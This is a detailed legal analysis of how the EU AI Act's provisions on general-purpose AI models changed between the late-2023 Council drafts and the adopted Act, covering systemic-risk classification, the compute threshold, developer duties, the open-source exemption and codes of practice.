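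Article A of the Council of the EU's 28 November draft listed three grounds for putting a model in the top tier: high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach", and a decision of the AI Office. The list had no "and" or "or", so it was unclear whether a model had to meet all three grounds or only one. Other parts of the draft offer support for both readings. The ground for decisions required capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)", and the definition of a model with systemic risk mentioned only capabilities, so a widely used model without high-impact capabilities did not fit it. But Article B required a developer to notify the Commission when its model met "(a) or (b)", and requiring an official decision on top of the other two grounds would be strange. "Or" is the better reading, though a developer whose model qualified only through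 its reach could have contested it.

The 6 December draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, made clear that a model needed to meet only one of the listed grounds by adding the word "any". This change alone would have widened the tier, or at least removed an argument for a narrower one. But the negotiators also removed reach from the list, which left only two grounds, capabilities and an official decision. After the deletion, the decision ground still referred to capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)", although point b) was now the decision itself. Article 51 of the adopted Act refers to point (a) alone and formally gives the decision to the Commission.

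A model's reach moved into Annex YY, which lists the criteria for official decisions. In November the annex had three entries, covering the model's parameters or data, its training cost and its benchmark results. The December version added the computing used for training, the kinds of input and output a model handles, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The sentence on 10,000 business users sits between two lettered entries, with a stray number 4 before it and an unclosed bracket, so it may have been pasted from another list. The number of registered end users comes next, without October's figure of 45 million.

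Annex XIII of the adopted Act organises these criteria into seven factors: the model's size, its data, the computing used to train it, its inputs and outputs, its measured capabilities, its reach and its end users. A model that has reached 10,000 registered business users in the EU is still presumed to have a high impact on the market, but that presumption now supports only one of the seven factors.

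The move shifted the first step from the company to the Commission. Suppose a company sells a modest bookkeeping model, general enough to meet the definition, to 12,000 European firms. Under the November draft, on the better reading, the company had to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching its ten-thousandth customer and then argue that the model did not belong in the top tier. Under the December draft and the adopted Act, it has to do neither, and the model enters the top tier only if the Commission decides to put it there.

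Recital 111 still reflects the older idea that either capabilities or reach can qualify a model, since it joins the two with "or". The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, cites the recital together with Article 51 and Annex XIII to argue that reach counts as well as capability. The letter is right that the Commission may designate a model for its "impact", but a recital cannot add a ground to the article, so reach alone does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk tier.

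### A worked example

Researchers often estimate the computing in a training run with a simple formula:

training computing ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change, which gives the six. Take a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family of 2024:

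6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The 28 November draft set the threshold for presuming systemic risk at 10²⁶ operations. This model had used 36% of that, so the presumption did not apply. Eight days later the threshold was 10²⁵, and the model's computing was 3.6 times that amount. With the same number of parameters, the developer would have needed almost 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ and a little over 4 trillion to reach 10²⁵.

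Under the November draft, the model would have avoided only the presumption that it had high-impact capabilities. It could still have been found to have them if "appropriate technical tools", including benchmarks, showed that it matched the most advanced models. But neither draft named a benchmark or a score, so the developer and the AI Office would have had to argue about capabilities with no agreed test. The computing threshold lets them start with a calculation instead.

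The November figure of 10²⁶ was at the top of the range under discussion. Kutterer reports proposals from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ and traces the suggestion of 10²⁶ to a prominent July 2023 paper on regulating frontier models, which offered it as an example. A threshold of 10²¹ would have covered nearly every large language model then in use. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so a threshold of 10²⁵ covered a model already in use, while 10²⁶ probably covered none.

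The word "cumulative", added on 6 December, also brings in more models. Under Recital 111, the total includes all computing used to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on selected material). If a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the main run and 3 × 10²⁴ on synthetic data and fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. Under the November wording, "the amount of compute used for its training", the developer could have tried to count only the main run.

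(Readers of the 2023 literature should watch the abbreviation. Both Kutterer and the European AI Forum explain FLOPs as operations *per second*, which is the speed of a computer. The Act counts the total number of operations, however long the training takes.)

### What is mandatory and what is optional

A developer whose model meets the capability condition "shall notify" the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. Since the 6 December draft, the two weeks have run from when the developer knows that the model will meet the condition. This may be long before the training run ends, because developers normally plan its size in advance.

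The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explicitly state that a developer may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, and therefore before the model is on the market, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification must include the estimated amount of computation and the method behind the estimate.

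The Commission has more discretion in this procedure than developers do. It "may" designate a model if it discovers that the model presents systemic risk and nobody has notified it. It also "may" designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. This discretion matters less for models over the computing threshold, because under Article 51 such a model "shall be classified" in the top tier if it has the relevant capabilities, and exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that it does. A developer that fails to notify the Commission of such a model has still breached its duty to do so. If a model is below the threshold and its capabilities are in dispute, designation may be the only practical way to bring it into the tier, but the Commission is not obliged to designate it.

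The criteria in Annex XIII give the European Commission wide discretion over which models to designate. In its answers to companies' questions, the Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. A fairly small model that can run long tasks by itself is therefore a plausible candidate, though the annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria or set a score that a developer could stay under to avoid designation.

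The Commission also "shall ensure" that it publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date. This wording hardly changed between November 2023 and the adopted Act. The duty is binding but has no deadline, and the Commission must respect trade secrets and intellectual property when carrying it out.

### How a developer can contest its classification

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" to its notification to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. If the arguments fall short, the Commission "shall" reject them. Neither draft set a deadline for the Commission to answer, and the adopted article does not either.

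This is a harder case to make than the one the presidency outlined in October, when a developer could have argued simply that its model was not very capable. Read literally, the text from November onwards requires the developer to prove that its model is safe even though it meets the condition. The guidelines seem more lenient. According to Orrick, they put the burden on the provider to rebut the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, which suggests that a developer may still argue that its model is not capable enough.

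A developer can more easily argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities as the model ages. The standard for those capabilities is relative to the most advanced models, so it rises whenever a better one appears, while the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP stays the same. A new model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have matched the leading models in 2023 but could be far behind them in 2026. The law still presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, and its developer has to provide evidence that it doesn't.

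Kutterer compares the procedure with those in two other EU laws. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, a company that disputes its designation has to go to court, as Zalando and Amazon did. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company can first put its case to the Commission, and the negotiators chose a similar approach for AI models. Kutterer suggests they may have done so because so little was known about the systemic risks of highly capable models.

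The adopted Act lets a developer ask for a reassessment after the Commission has designated its model, an option that was in neither draft. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The developer must wait at least six months after the designation before asking, and at least another six if the Commission upholds it. The Commission only has to take the request into account and "may" decide to reassess.

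### Who can change the threshold

Under the 28 November draft, the Commission could update the thresholds by implementing act, subject to a vote in the committee of national officials. In a cover note, the presidency told the governments it intended to insist on implementing acts because they gave member states more involvement. It also warned that it would have to concede some cases to Parliament, and asked which of six cases the governments considered critical. The six included the FLOP threshold and the annex of designation criteria.

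By 6 December the drafters had changed both to delegated acts but left the cross-reference to Article 74(2), which in November was the provision on the committee procedure. The adopted article refers instead to Article 97, the provision on delegated acts.

The change took away member states' committee vote. The Commission consults national experts on a delegated act, but they do not vote on it, and a government that dislikes the result needs a qualified majority in the Council to block it. Parliament gained a veto. The governments' loss was limited, however, because only the Commission can draft an update under either procedure, so a group of governments that wants a different number can do little but ask for one.

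Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief the member states that September. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism.

The final text seems to strengthen the governments' case, because the verb changed again after 6 December. In both drafts the Commission "is empowered" to amend the threshold, but under Article 51(3) it "shall adopt" delegated acts to do so. This duty applies only when an amendment is necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission decides in the first instance whether it is necessary. A government would therefore find it easier to cite the "shall" in a letter than to rely on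 it in court.

The Act also doesn't settle whether the computing threshold should rise or fall. Article 51 and recital 111 mention better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an adjustment. If the aim is to cover every model that can do a certain amount of harm, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computing. But cheaper computing lets more companies pass the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the Act is meant to cover only the leading models. The relative standard for high-impact capabilities favours raising it. However, a model doesn't become less dangerous when a rival releases a stronger one, and a higher threshold without good capability tests would leave more to the Commission's discretion. Kutterer expected in January 2024 that any computing threshold would "decay over time",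 because smaller models trained on more and better data were already outperforming larger ones.

### The rule since August 2025

The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission published its guidelines two weeks earlier, and *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) presents them as a way to give companies legal certainty. The guidelines could clarify the duty to notify, but they cannot change the numerical threshold in Article 51.

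The computing threshold soon looked outdated. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it.

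Counts of the models already above the threshold are less reliable. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a vendor's blog post, relays a figure of more than 30 from the research group Epoch AI but labels the evidence "weak". The order of magnitude is consistent with Bertuzzi's report. How many models have also passed 10²⁶ is harder to establish, since developers of the largest models seldom publish how much computing they used for training and outsiders have to infer it. Any assessment of how a return to the November 2023 figure would change the top tier therefore relies on estimates for both counts.

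The Commission should know more, because developers have to send it their figures. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on model providers since 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk or any decision designating one. A company that builds on someone else's model can compare a published or estimated figure for its training compute with the 10²⁵ threshold, but without the list it has no official way to check whether the developer has notified the Commission of the model or successfully contested its classification.

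## Which duties bind every model and which only the most capable

The classification matters because the Act has two lists of duties for model developers. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Parliament's mandate of June 2023 had a single list, Article 28b, for every foundation model. By the time the Act was adopted, the negotiators had dropped some duties, added others and moved several between "all models" and "systemic risk only".

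Two hypothetical models help show how the obligations shifted. A start-up trained the smaller one with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a large company trained the larger one with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold in every draft falls between these two amounts.

### Parliament's single list

The text of Article 28b is in the four-column document that the Council of the EU circulated on 24 November 2023, twelve days before the last trilogue began. The row had only a note, in place of agreed wording, that the article was subject to the talks on foundation models.

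Parliament wanted every developer to "demonstrate" that it had identified, reduced and mitigated the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights or to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. A developer that had reduced the risks but couldn't prove it would therefore have been in breach. Developers could have used only datasets subject to "appropriate data governance measures". Their models would have had to reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct a model), safety and cybersecurity. Article 28b listed evaluation with independent experts as one way to check this.

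Developers also had to save energy, run a quality management system, register the model in an EU database and keep their technical documentation for ten years. Those whose models were for generative systems had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called these duties positive steps but argued that imposing all of them in full on every developer was unnecessary. Doing so, it argued, would strengthen companies that already had a large lead, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The later drafts moved toward Bruegel's position.

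| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and mitigate risks | All | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only |
| Cybersecurity | All | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only |
| Report serious incidents | None | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only |
| Evaluate the model | All | All | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only |
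| Adversarial testing | Not named | Describe it, if done | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only |
| Help with codes of practice | None | Systemic risk only | None | None |
| Technical documentation | All | All | All, with extra items for systemic risk | As on 6 December |
| Information for companies building on the model | All | All | All | All |
| Energy | All: reduce and log use | None | All document; systemic risk also report | All document |
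| Copyright policy | None | All | All | All |
| Training summary | Generative models, protected works | All models, all content | As on 28 November | As on 28 November |
| Mark synthetic content | None | Models that generate it | Moved to Article 52 | Systems that generate it |
| Quality management, registration | All | None | None | None |
| Safeguards against illegal output | Generative models | None | None | None |

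Most of the cuts to the start-up's duties came before 28 November. By then it no longer had to mitigate risks or protect its model against attack, and the duties in the last two rows of the table no longer applied to either company. The large company's duty on risks had also narrowed. It had covered any reasonably foreseeable risk to the listed interests, but now covered only "systemic risks at Union level". Parliament's Article 28b would have covered the risk that the company's model sometimes gives an individual patient bad medical advice, but the later drafts probably wouldn't unless the harm could spread at scale. However, the large company now had to report serious incidents, which Article 28b had not required.

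Some data governance provisions survived. The technical annex of 6 December requires developers to describe their measures "to detect the unsuitability of data sources" and their methods for finding biases. This is close to Parliament's wording, and the adopted annex keeps it. But Parliament would have required developers to take such measures, whereas the annex only requires a description of them "where applicable", so a developer that never looked for bias has little to describe.

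### Evaluation and adversarial testing

In the Council of the EU's 28 November draft, Article C required every developer to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". Eight days later, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* moved this sentence to Article D, which listed the duties for models with systemic risk. Developers of those models still had to comply, since both lists applied to them, but other developers no longer had this duty.

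In the December draft, the negotiators lengthened the top tier's list of duties and lowered its entry threshold, so developers of models between the two drafts' thresholds took on more duties. A model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, like the one in the earlier worked example, was presumably an ordinary model in November, so its developer owed an evaluation but no systemic risk assessment. In December the same model entered the top tier, and its developer still had to evaluate it but also had to assess systemic risks, report incidents and secure the model.

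There is a decent case for sparing small developers, because state-of-the-art testing of every model with a billion parameters or more would be expensive and mostly find nothing alarming. But the move also makes oversight harder. Evaluations are the obvious way for the Commission to find out whether it should designate a model below the threshold, and the developers most likely to have that evidence now have no duty under Article 53 to produce it.

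Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, for example by tricking it into giving dangerous instructions. In November, it appeared only in the annex, under which developers had to describe such testing "where applicable", so a developer that had done none could leave the entry out. On 6 December the drafters added a duty to "conduct and document" it for the top tier only, which meant the large company had to do the testing but the start-up did not.

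The new sentence describes adversarial testing as additional to, or part of, "the obligation in Article C (1)(a)". That obligation was model evaluation in November, but it is technical documentation in the 6 December draft. The drafters probably wrote the sentence while evaluation was still in Article C and forgot to correct the reference when they moved evaluation.

The adopted Article 55 makes adversarial testing part of evaluation. This may have made the duty slightly stricter, since the requirement to use standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools now seems to cover adversarial tests too. The article leaves out Parliament's suggestion of independent experts. The December annex mentions "internal and/or external" testing, which suggests that a company's own staff can do it.

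The 6 December draft removed one duty from the large company. The November draft had required it to "engage with the Commission" to help draw up codes of practice, the documents that developers may use to show compliance. A company could therefore have broken the law by declining to help. The December draft kept only the accompanying phrase about "taking into account international approaches", which now applied to the AI Office. The change probably helped the company little, because a developer that stays away leaves the drafting to its competitors and critics.

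### The technical annex splits in two

In November, Annex XX had one list of contents for every model's technical documentation. The 6 December draft divided it. Section 1 applies to all models and covers their intended tasks, architecture, training data and computing. Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk and has three entries:

- how the developer evaluated the model, with results, criteria and known limitations
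- any adversarial testing, and adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning
- the system architecture, where applicable, meaning how the software components fit together

The final *Annex XI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) keeps the split between Sections 1 and 2. The code of practice follows it too. Its transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, covers Section 1, and a measure in the separate safety and security chapter covers Section 2.

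The start-up no longer has to document its evaluation methods or how it trained its model to refuse harmful requests. The large company still has to document both, as it did under the November text. Article 53 is not quite consistent with this, because it still requires every model's documentation to include "the results of its evaluation". For the start-up, that presumably means the results of whatever tests it chose to run.

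Section 1 also became lighter. Under the December draft, developers must provide information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and they no longer have to say what hardware they used for training or what hardware the model should run on. Another change added to both companies' duties. In November, developers could withhold information from companies building on their model if it was "already widely available". The December draft removed that exception, so a developer cannot just refer those companies to what others have published.

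Authorities see the documentation only if they ask for it. The November draft did not specify the documentation's purpose, but since 6 December the developer has had to keep it ready to provide "upon request" to the AI Office and national authorities. This is less work for both developers than filing it in advance, but an authority will learn nothing from the annex unless suspicion or curiosity leads it to ask.

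The division may change, because Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend the annex by delegated act as technology develops. Neither draft of the chapter had an equivalent provision. In principle, the Commission could move an entry on evaluation results from Section 2 to Section 1. It could not use this power to restore the duty to evaluate, because that duty is in the article rather than the annex.

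### Marking synthetic content

Under the November draft, if either model generated audio, images, video or text, its developer had to ensure that the outputs were marked in a machine-readable way and that software could detect them as artificial. The 6 December draft has only a bracketed note that the watermarking provision "has been moved to Art. 52", the transparency article, which became Article 50 of the adopted Act. LexBlog, a legal commentary site, described the rule agreed in December as a duty on providers to design *systems* so that their output is marked.

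This relieved both developers of the marking duty, but only as suppliers of models. If the large company also offers its own chatbot, it is the provider of a system and still has to mark the output. The start-up only licenses its model, so the duty falls instead on its customers, such as a small firm that has built a picture app on the model.

It isn't obvious that the duty should fall on the customer. The model's developer can often build a watermark into the way the model generates content, once for everyone, while a customer making an app may only be able to label the finished file. The customer can ask for a watermark in its contract, but a small customer of a large developer has little bargaining power. The arguments for the move are that the customer, as provider of the system, decides what reaches the public, and that the duty applies even if nobody can hold the original developer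 to account.

The move also affected the 2026 Omnibus reform. Negotiators discussed a transition period for the marking duty on providers of generative systems, but had not yet settled it by 17 April, according to the Council of the EU's note of that date. The Omnibus did not amend Article 53, as the European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, shows.

### From saving energy to recording it

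Parliament had asked developers to reduce their models' energy use once technical standards existed, and to design the models so that people could measure and log consumption. The November draft included neither duty. In its cover note, the presidency asked the governments only whether they could accept "measurements of energy consumption" in future codes of practice for models with systemic risk.

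In the 6 December draft, Article D required developers in the top tier to "keep track of, document and report" their model's known or estimated energy consumption. Section 1 of the annex required the same figure in the documentation of every model. Either way, a developer that didn't know the figure could estimate it from the computing it had used. The draft also called for standards on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, and for a Commission report on their progress every four years.

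The adopted Act keeps the figure in the annex and drops the separate duty to report. Both companies must now fill in an entry that the November text did not require. The large company no longer has to track and report consumption, which the 6 December text required, and must fill in the same entry as the start-up. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also places the requirement in the technical documentation under Article 53.

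That documentation goes to authorities on request, so the Act does not give the public an energy figure for any model. The entry also does not specify whether "energy consumption of the model" covers only training or also the electricity used to answer questions, which could be the larger part for a popular model. Article 53 does not require developers to use less energy, but Article 53(5) lets the Commission set out calculation methods by delegated act so that the figures are comparable.

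### Copyright

The copyright duties apply to every model, so both companies must meet them. Parliament's version required a summary only of "training data protected under copyright law", and only for generative models. The November draft extended this requirement to every general-purpose model and to all "content used for training". The broader duty is in one respect easier to meet, because a developer does not have to work out which of billions of web pages are protected.

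*AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on requirements referring to copyright*, by the German digital industry association Bitkom, called Parliament's requirements technically infeasible and a risk to trade secrets. Bitkom wanted to replace them with a requirement that developers report how they handled opt-outs. Under a 2019 EU directive, rightholders can opt their works out of text and data mining (automated copying and analysis), and a developer then needs their permission to mine those works. The November draft included a similar duty, to have a copyright policy that identifies and respects these opt-outs, but kept the summary requirement as well.

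*A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2023) quotes the December compromise as requiring developers to have a policy "to respect Union copyright law". The 26 January 2024 summary from the presidency of the Council of the EU still used "respect". The adopted text requires a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights", so the verb probably changed during the final legal and linguistic revision. "Comply with" is the more usual legal term and leaves less room to argue that good intentions are enough. The practical difference is small, because developers already had to obey copyright law and the new duty is to have a policy. "Related rights" may matter more, since it clearly covers the rights of performers and record producers. A recital in the 6 December draft already used that phrase.

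The same recital says a developer should follow the policy duty wherever it trained its model, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under looser copyright rules. Because this is a "should" in a recital, a developer that trained abroad could dispute how far it extends the article. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, read the recital as a condition of access to the EU market rather than an attempt to set a global standard.

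Developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. Under a draft recital of 6 December, marked as Parliament's proposal, this summary was to be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", listing the main data collections and describing other sources in narrative form. The adopted *Recital 107* uses the phrase "generally comprehensive" and adds that the summary should take account of trade secrets. The European Commission's template for the summary covers public and private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data, according to its *General FAQ*. A newspaper can therefore learn from the summary that a developer scraped the web, but often not whether its own articles were in the training data.

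Developers had complained that documentation of this sort would make them targets. Taylor Wessing replied that this is true only of a developer that trained its model outside the limits of the copyright exception. That seems a little too simple, since those limits were in dispute and a careful developer could still be sued. But nobody can check whether a developer observed the opt-outs without some information about the data it used.

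### The open-source exemption

Parliament exempted most free and open-source AI components from the Act but expressly excluded foundation models from that exemption. Article 28b also applied to models "provided under free and open source licences". The articles of the 28 November draft contained no exemption for models, though the presidency asked governments whether they could accept one for open-source models without systemic risk.

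The 6 December draft contained two competing versions of the exemption for open-source models. Article 2(x) would have exempted these models from the whole Act except for a listed set of duties. Articles C(4) and D(4) would have exempted them only from the duties in Article C, and only if they posed no systemic risk. According to a note, adopting Article 2(x) would have meant deleting Article C(4).

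| | Article 2(x) | Articles C(4) and D(4) | Adopted Article 53(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the smaller model's developer still owes if the model is open | Training summary; in brackets, copyright policy and help for high-risk providers | Training summary, on the likely reading | Training summary, copyright policy, cooperation with authorities |
| What the larger model's developer still owes if the model is open | The same, plus the systemic-risk duties | All duties | All duties |

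The exemption in Article C(4) did not cover the duty in "paragraph 1(e)", but the December version of Article C ended at point (d). Point (e) had been the training summary in November, so the drafters probably forgot to update the letter. Taken literally, the exemption would have covered every duty in the article.

The fault in Article 2(x) was more serious. It preserved the Article D duties for models with systemic risk, but not the Article B duty to notify the Commission of such a model, or the technical documentation requirement. Read literally, the article would have let the large company publish its model's weights without telling the Commission that the model had passed the threshold or owing the AI Office any record of how it was built. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, but exempting someone from a whole law and then listing the duties that still apply risks leaving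 some out.

Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo reported for Reuters during the final trilogue that a leaked compromise would exempt open-source AI unless it was high-risk or served a banned purpose. That exemption closely matches the sentence on open-source *systems* in Article 2(x). The 6 December draft shows that the sentence on models kept more duties.

The adopted rule uses the structure of Article C(4). An open-source developer below the threshold does not have to prepare the technical documentation, including the energy figure, or the information for companies building on its model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Only Article 2(x) had included keeping the copyright duty as a possibility. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that all providers must publish the summary.

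To qualify, a developer must let others access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. According to Taylor Wessing, a recital in the leaked January text also excluded models offered for a price or otherwise monetised, including through the use of personal data.

Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* made the fullest case for an exemption. The company, which releases open models itself, argued that outsiders can inspect such models for faults, and that European firms can build on them without spending tens of millions of euros or handing their data to a foreign supplier. It objected mainly that Article 28b treated an independent researcher who shares an improved version of someone else's model, and who has no compliance department, like a corporation releasing a powerful new one.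 The employers' organisation Polish Confederation Lewiatan, in its *AI Act Trilogue Recommendations* (2023), wanted the exemption to cover foundation models, for consistency with the Act's technology-neutral approach.

However, publishing a model's weights does not reveal what its developer trained it on or where it fails. A company that builds a recruitment tool on an open model needs to know the model's limitations as much as a customer of a closed one does, and Article 53(2) removes the open model developer's duty to tell that company about them. Published weights are also practically impossible to recall. The 6 December draft's recital on systemic risk lists release strategies and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence such risk. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, while a user of a closed model can do so only if the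 developer allows it.

The final rule gives no exemption to the most capable models, for which the argument about irreversible release is strongest. Stability AI's argument is strongest for researchers and hobbyists, but the rule does not depend on who the developer is. A large company with a compliance department gets the same exemption as a lone researcher if it releases a model of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP under an open licence and doesn't monetise it.

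## The legal force of codes of practice

Articles 53 and 55 impose duties but leave much of the detail open. For example, a developer in the top tier must mitigate systemic risks, but Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how often. Codes of practice are meant to supply that detail. Between November 2023 and July 2026, negotiators repeatedly changed how strongly following a code counts as evidence of compliance and what a developer must do if it refuses to follow one.

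### The non-paper of 18 November 2023

The proposal that relied most heavily on codes was a non-paper, a position paper without official status. France, Germany and Italy circulated it on 18 November 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. In the paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, they opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models. In the meantime, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow principles the G7 countries were developing in their Hiroshima process.

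The only mandatory element was the model card, a document that describes how a model works, what it can do and where it fails. Developers would have had to write one for each foundation model and make it available. They would have based the contents on their own best practices, and the governments gave as examples the number of parameters, the intended use, potential limitations, and the results of bias studies and security testing. Because the governments opposed "a two-tier approach", the same rule would have applied to start-ups and to the developers of the most powerful models.

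Very little of this would have been enforceable. If a developer had published a card that left out a known weakness, another company could have reported it to an "AI governance body", which could also have checked cards itself. The authority would have made the suspected violation public, but the developer would not have been fined.

Agence Europe reported that sanctions could follow repeated breaches of the code, but the non-paper set out more steps. After an observation period, if developers had repeatedly failed to correct reported breaches, a sanction system "could then be set up", following an analysis and an impact assessment. Setting one up would probably have required new legislation. Only breaches of transparency requirements counted, so a developer that honestly described an insecure model on its model card would not have made sanctions more likely.

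### From a substitute for duties to evidence of compliance

Ten days later, the Council of the EU's 28 November draft included codes, now called codes of practice, but they no longer replaced statutory obligations as they would have under the non-paper. The obligations were in Articles C and D, the forerunners of Articles 53 and 55, and a developer could "demonstrate compliance" with them by adhering to a code that the Commission had approved. A developer that ignored the code still had to meet every obligation, and one that broke a promise in the code broke the law only if it also failed to meet the underlying obligation.

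Neither the Council's general approach nor Parliament's mandate had used codes of practice for models. The model card remained only in a footnote, which called for a recital on "the possibility to use model cards" for technical documentation.

The drafters then revised nearly every rule on codes between 28 November and 6 December.

| | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
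| Content of codes | Codes "shall cover" the duties | AI Office and Board "shall aim to ensure" that they do | As on 6 December |
| Invitation to join | Commission "shall invite all" developers | AI Office "may invite all" | As on 6 December |
| Presumption of conformity | From an approved code | From a harmonised standard | From a harmonised standard, as far as it covers the duties |
| Developer outside the code | Shows other means "to the Commission" | Shows them "for approval of the Commission" | Shows them "for assessment by the Commission" |
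| No adequate code | No provision | Commission "may intervene" by implementing act | Commission "may provide" common rules by implementing act |

Under the November wording, a code that ignored cybersecurity would have failed a legal requirement, and the Commission could hardly have approved it. Under "shall aim to ensure", such an omission does not make a code unlawful. The 6 December draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, partly made up for this by requiring the AI Office and the Board to assess whether each code covered the duties and to publish the result.

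The weaker verb has already made a difference in one case, the training-data summary. The adopted article, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice* (2024), lists the summary's level of detail among the issues for a code. The AI Office instead wrote a template for the summary, outside the code finished in July 2025, which would have been hard to reconcile with "shall cover". This choice also affects developers, because every provider has to use the template, while following the code is voluntary.

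The change from "shall invite" to "may invite" made less difference, since an invitation never obliged a company to accept. A change to a nearby verb mattered more to developers of ordinary models. In the November text, their participation "shall be limited" to documentation and similar matters, unless they asked to join the full code. On 6 December this became "should be limited". In the adopted Act, their adherence "may be limited" to the duties in Article 53, which leaves the choice to the developer.

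### The presumption of conformity

Under a presumption of conformity, the authority assumes that a developer complies unless it has evidence to the contrary. Without the presumption, the developer has to persuade the authority that its measures are good enough.

In the November draft, a developer that adhered to an approved code had this advantage for every duty the code covered, although the Commission kept its enforcement powers. On 6 December the advantage moved to developers that comply with a European harmonised standard, a technical specification that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Developers "may rely on" a code only until such a standard exists. Kutterer, working from a compromise text dated 7 December, describes the same arrangement.

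If the Commission doubted that a signatory was testing its models thoroughly enough for dangerous capabilities, the signatory could, under the November text, have cited its adherence to the code and left the Commission to prove a breach. Under the adopted Act, adherence is evidence in the signatory's favour, but the Commission may find it insufficient.

The change made sense because developers help draw up the codes, so a presumption based on a code would have let them help decide when the regulator must presume that they comply. Standards also raise this problem, since companies sit on the committees that write them, but those committees follow an established procedure that requires consensus.

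The presumption now depends on a harmonised standard, but when the duties began to apply in August 2025, there was none for general-purpose models and the Commission had not requested one. Signatories do get some benefit from the Commission's enforcement policy. The Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep their commitments, and that it may take those commitments into account when setting a fine. But it can change this policy far more easily than Parliament and the Council can amend the Act.

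### The Commission's fallback power

Under the November draft, the duties would still have applied if developers had failed to agree on a code, but nobody would have had a specific power to fill in the details. A developer that preferred vague duties therefore had a reason to delay agreement on a code.

Paragraph 9 of the article on codes in the 6 December text changed this. If a code was not finished in time, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could "intervene by means of implementing acts to cover the obligations". Developers that stalled now risked having the Commission write the rules without them. A drafting note beneath the paragraph reads "But instead, bracketed part in 4CD is un-bracketed". This appears to be half of a trade, but the note doesn't make clear what the other half was.

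By 26 January 2024, the draft empowered the Commission to provide "common rules for the implementation" of the duties. This wording is slightly narrower than "cover", because it more clearly limits the Commission to spelling out existing duties. The adopted Article 56 also requires the examination procedure, in which a committee of national officials votes on the rules.

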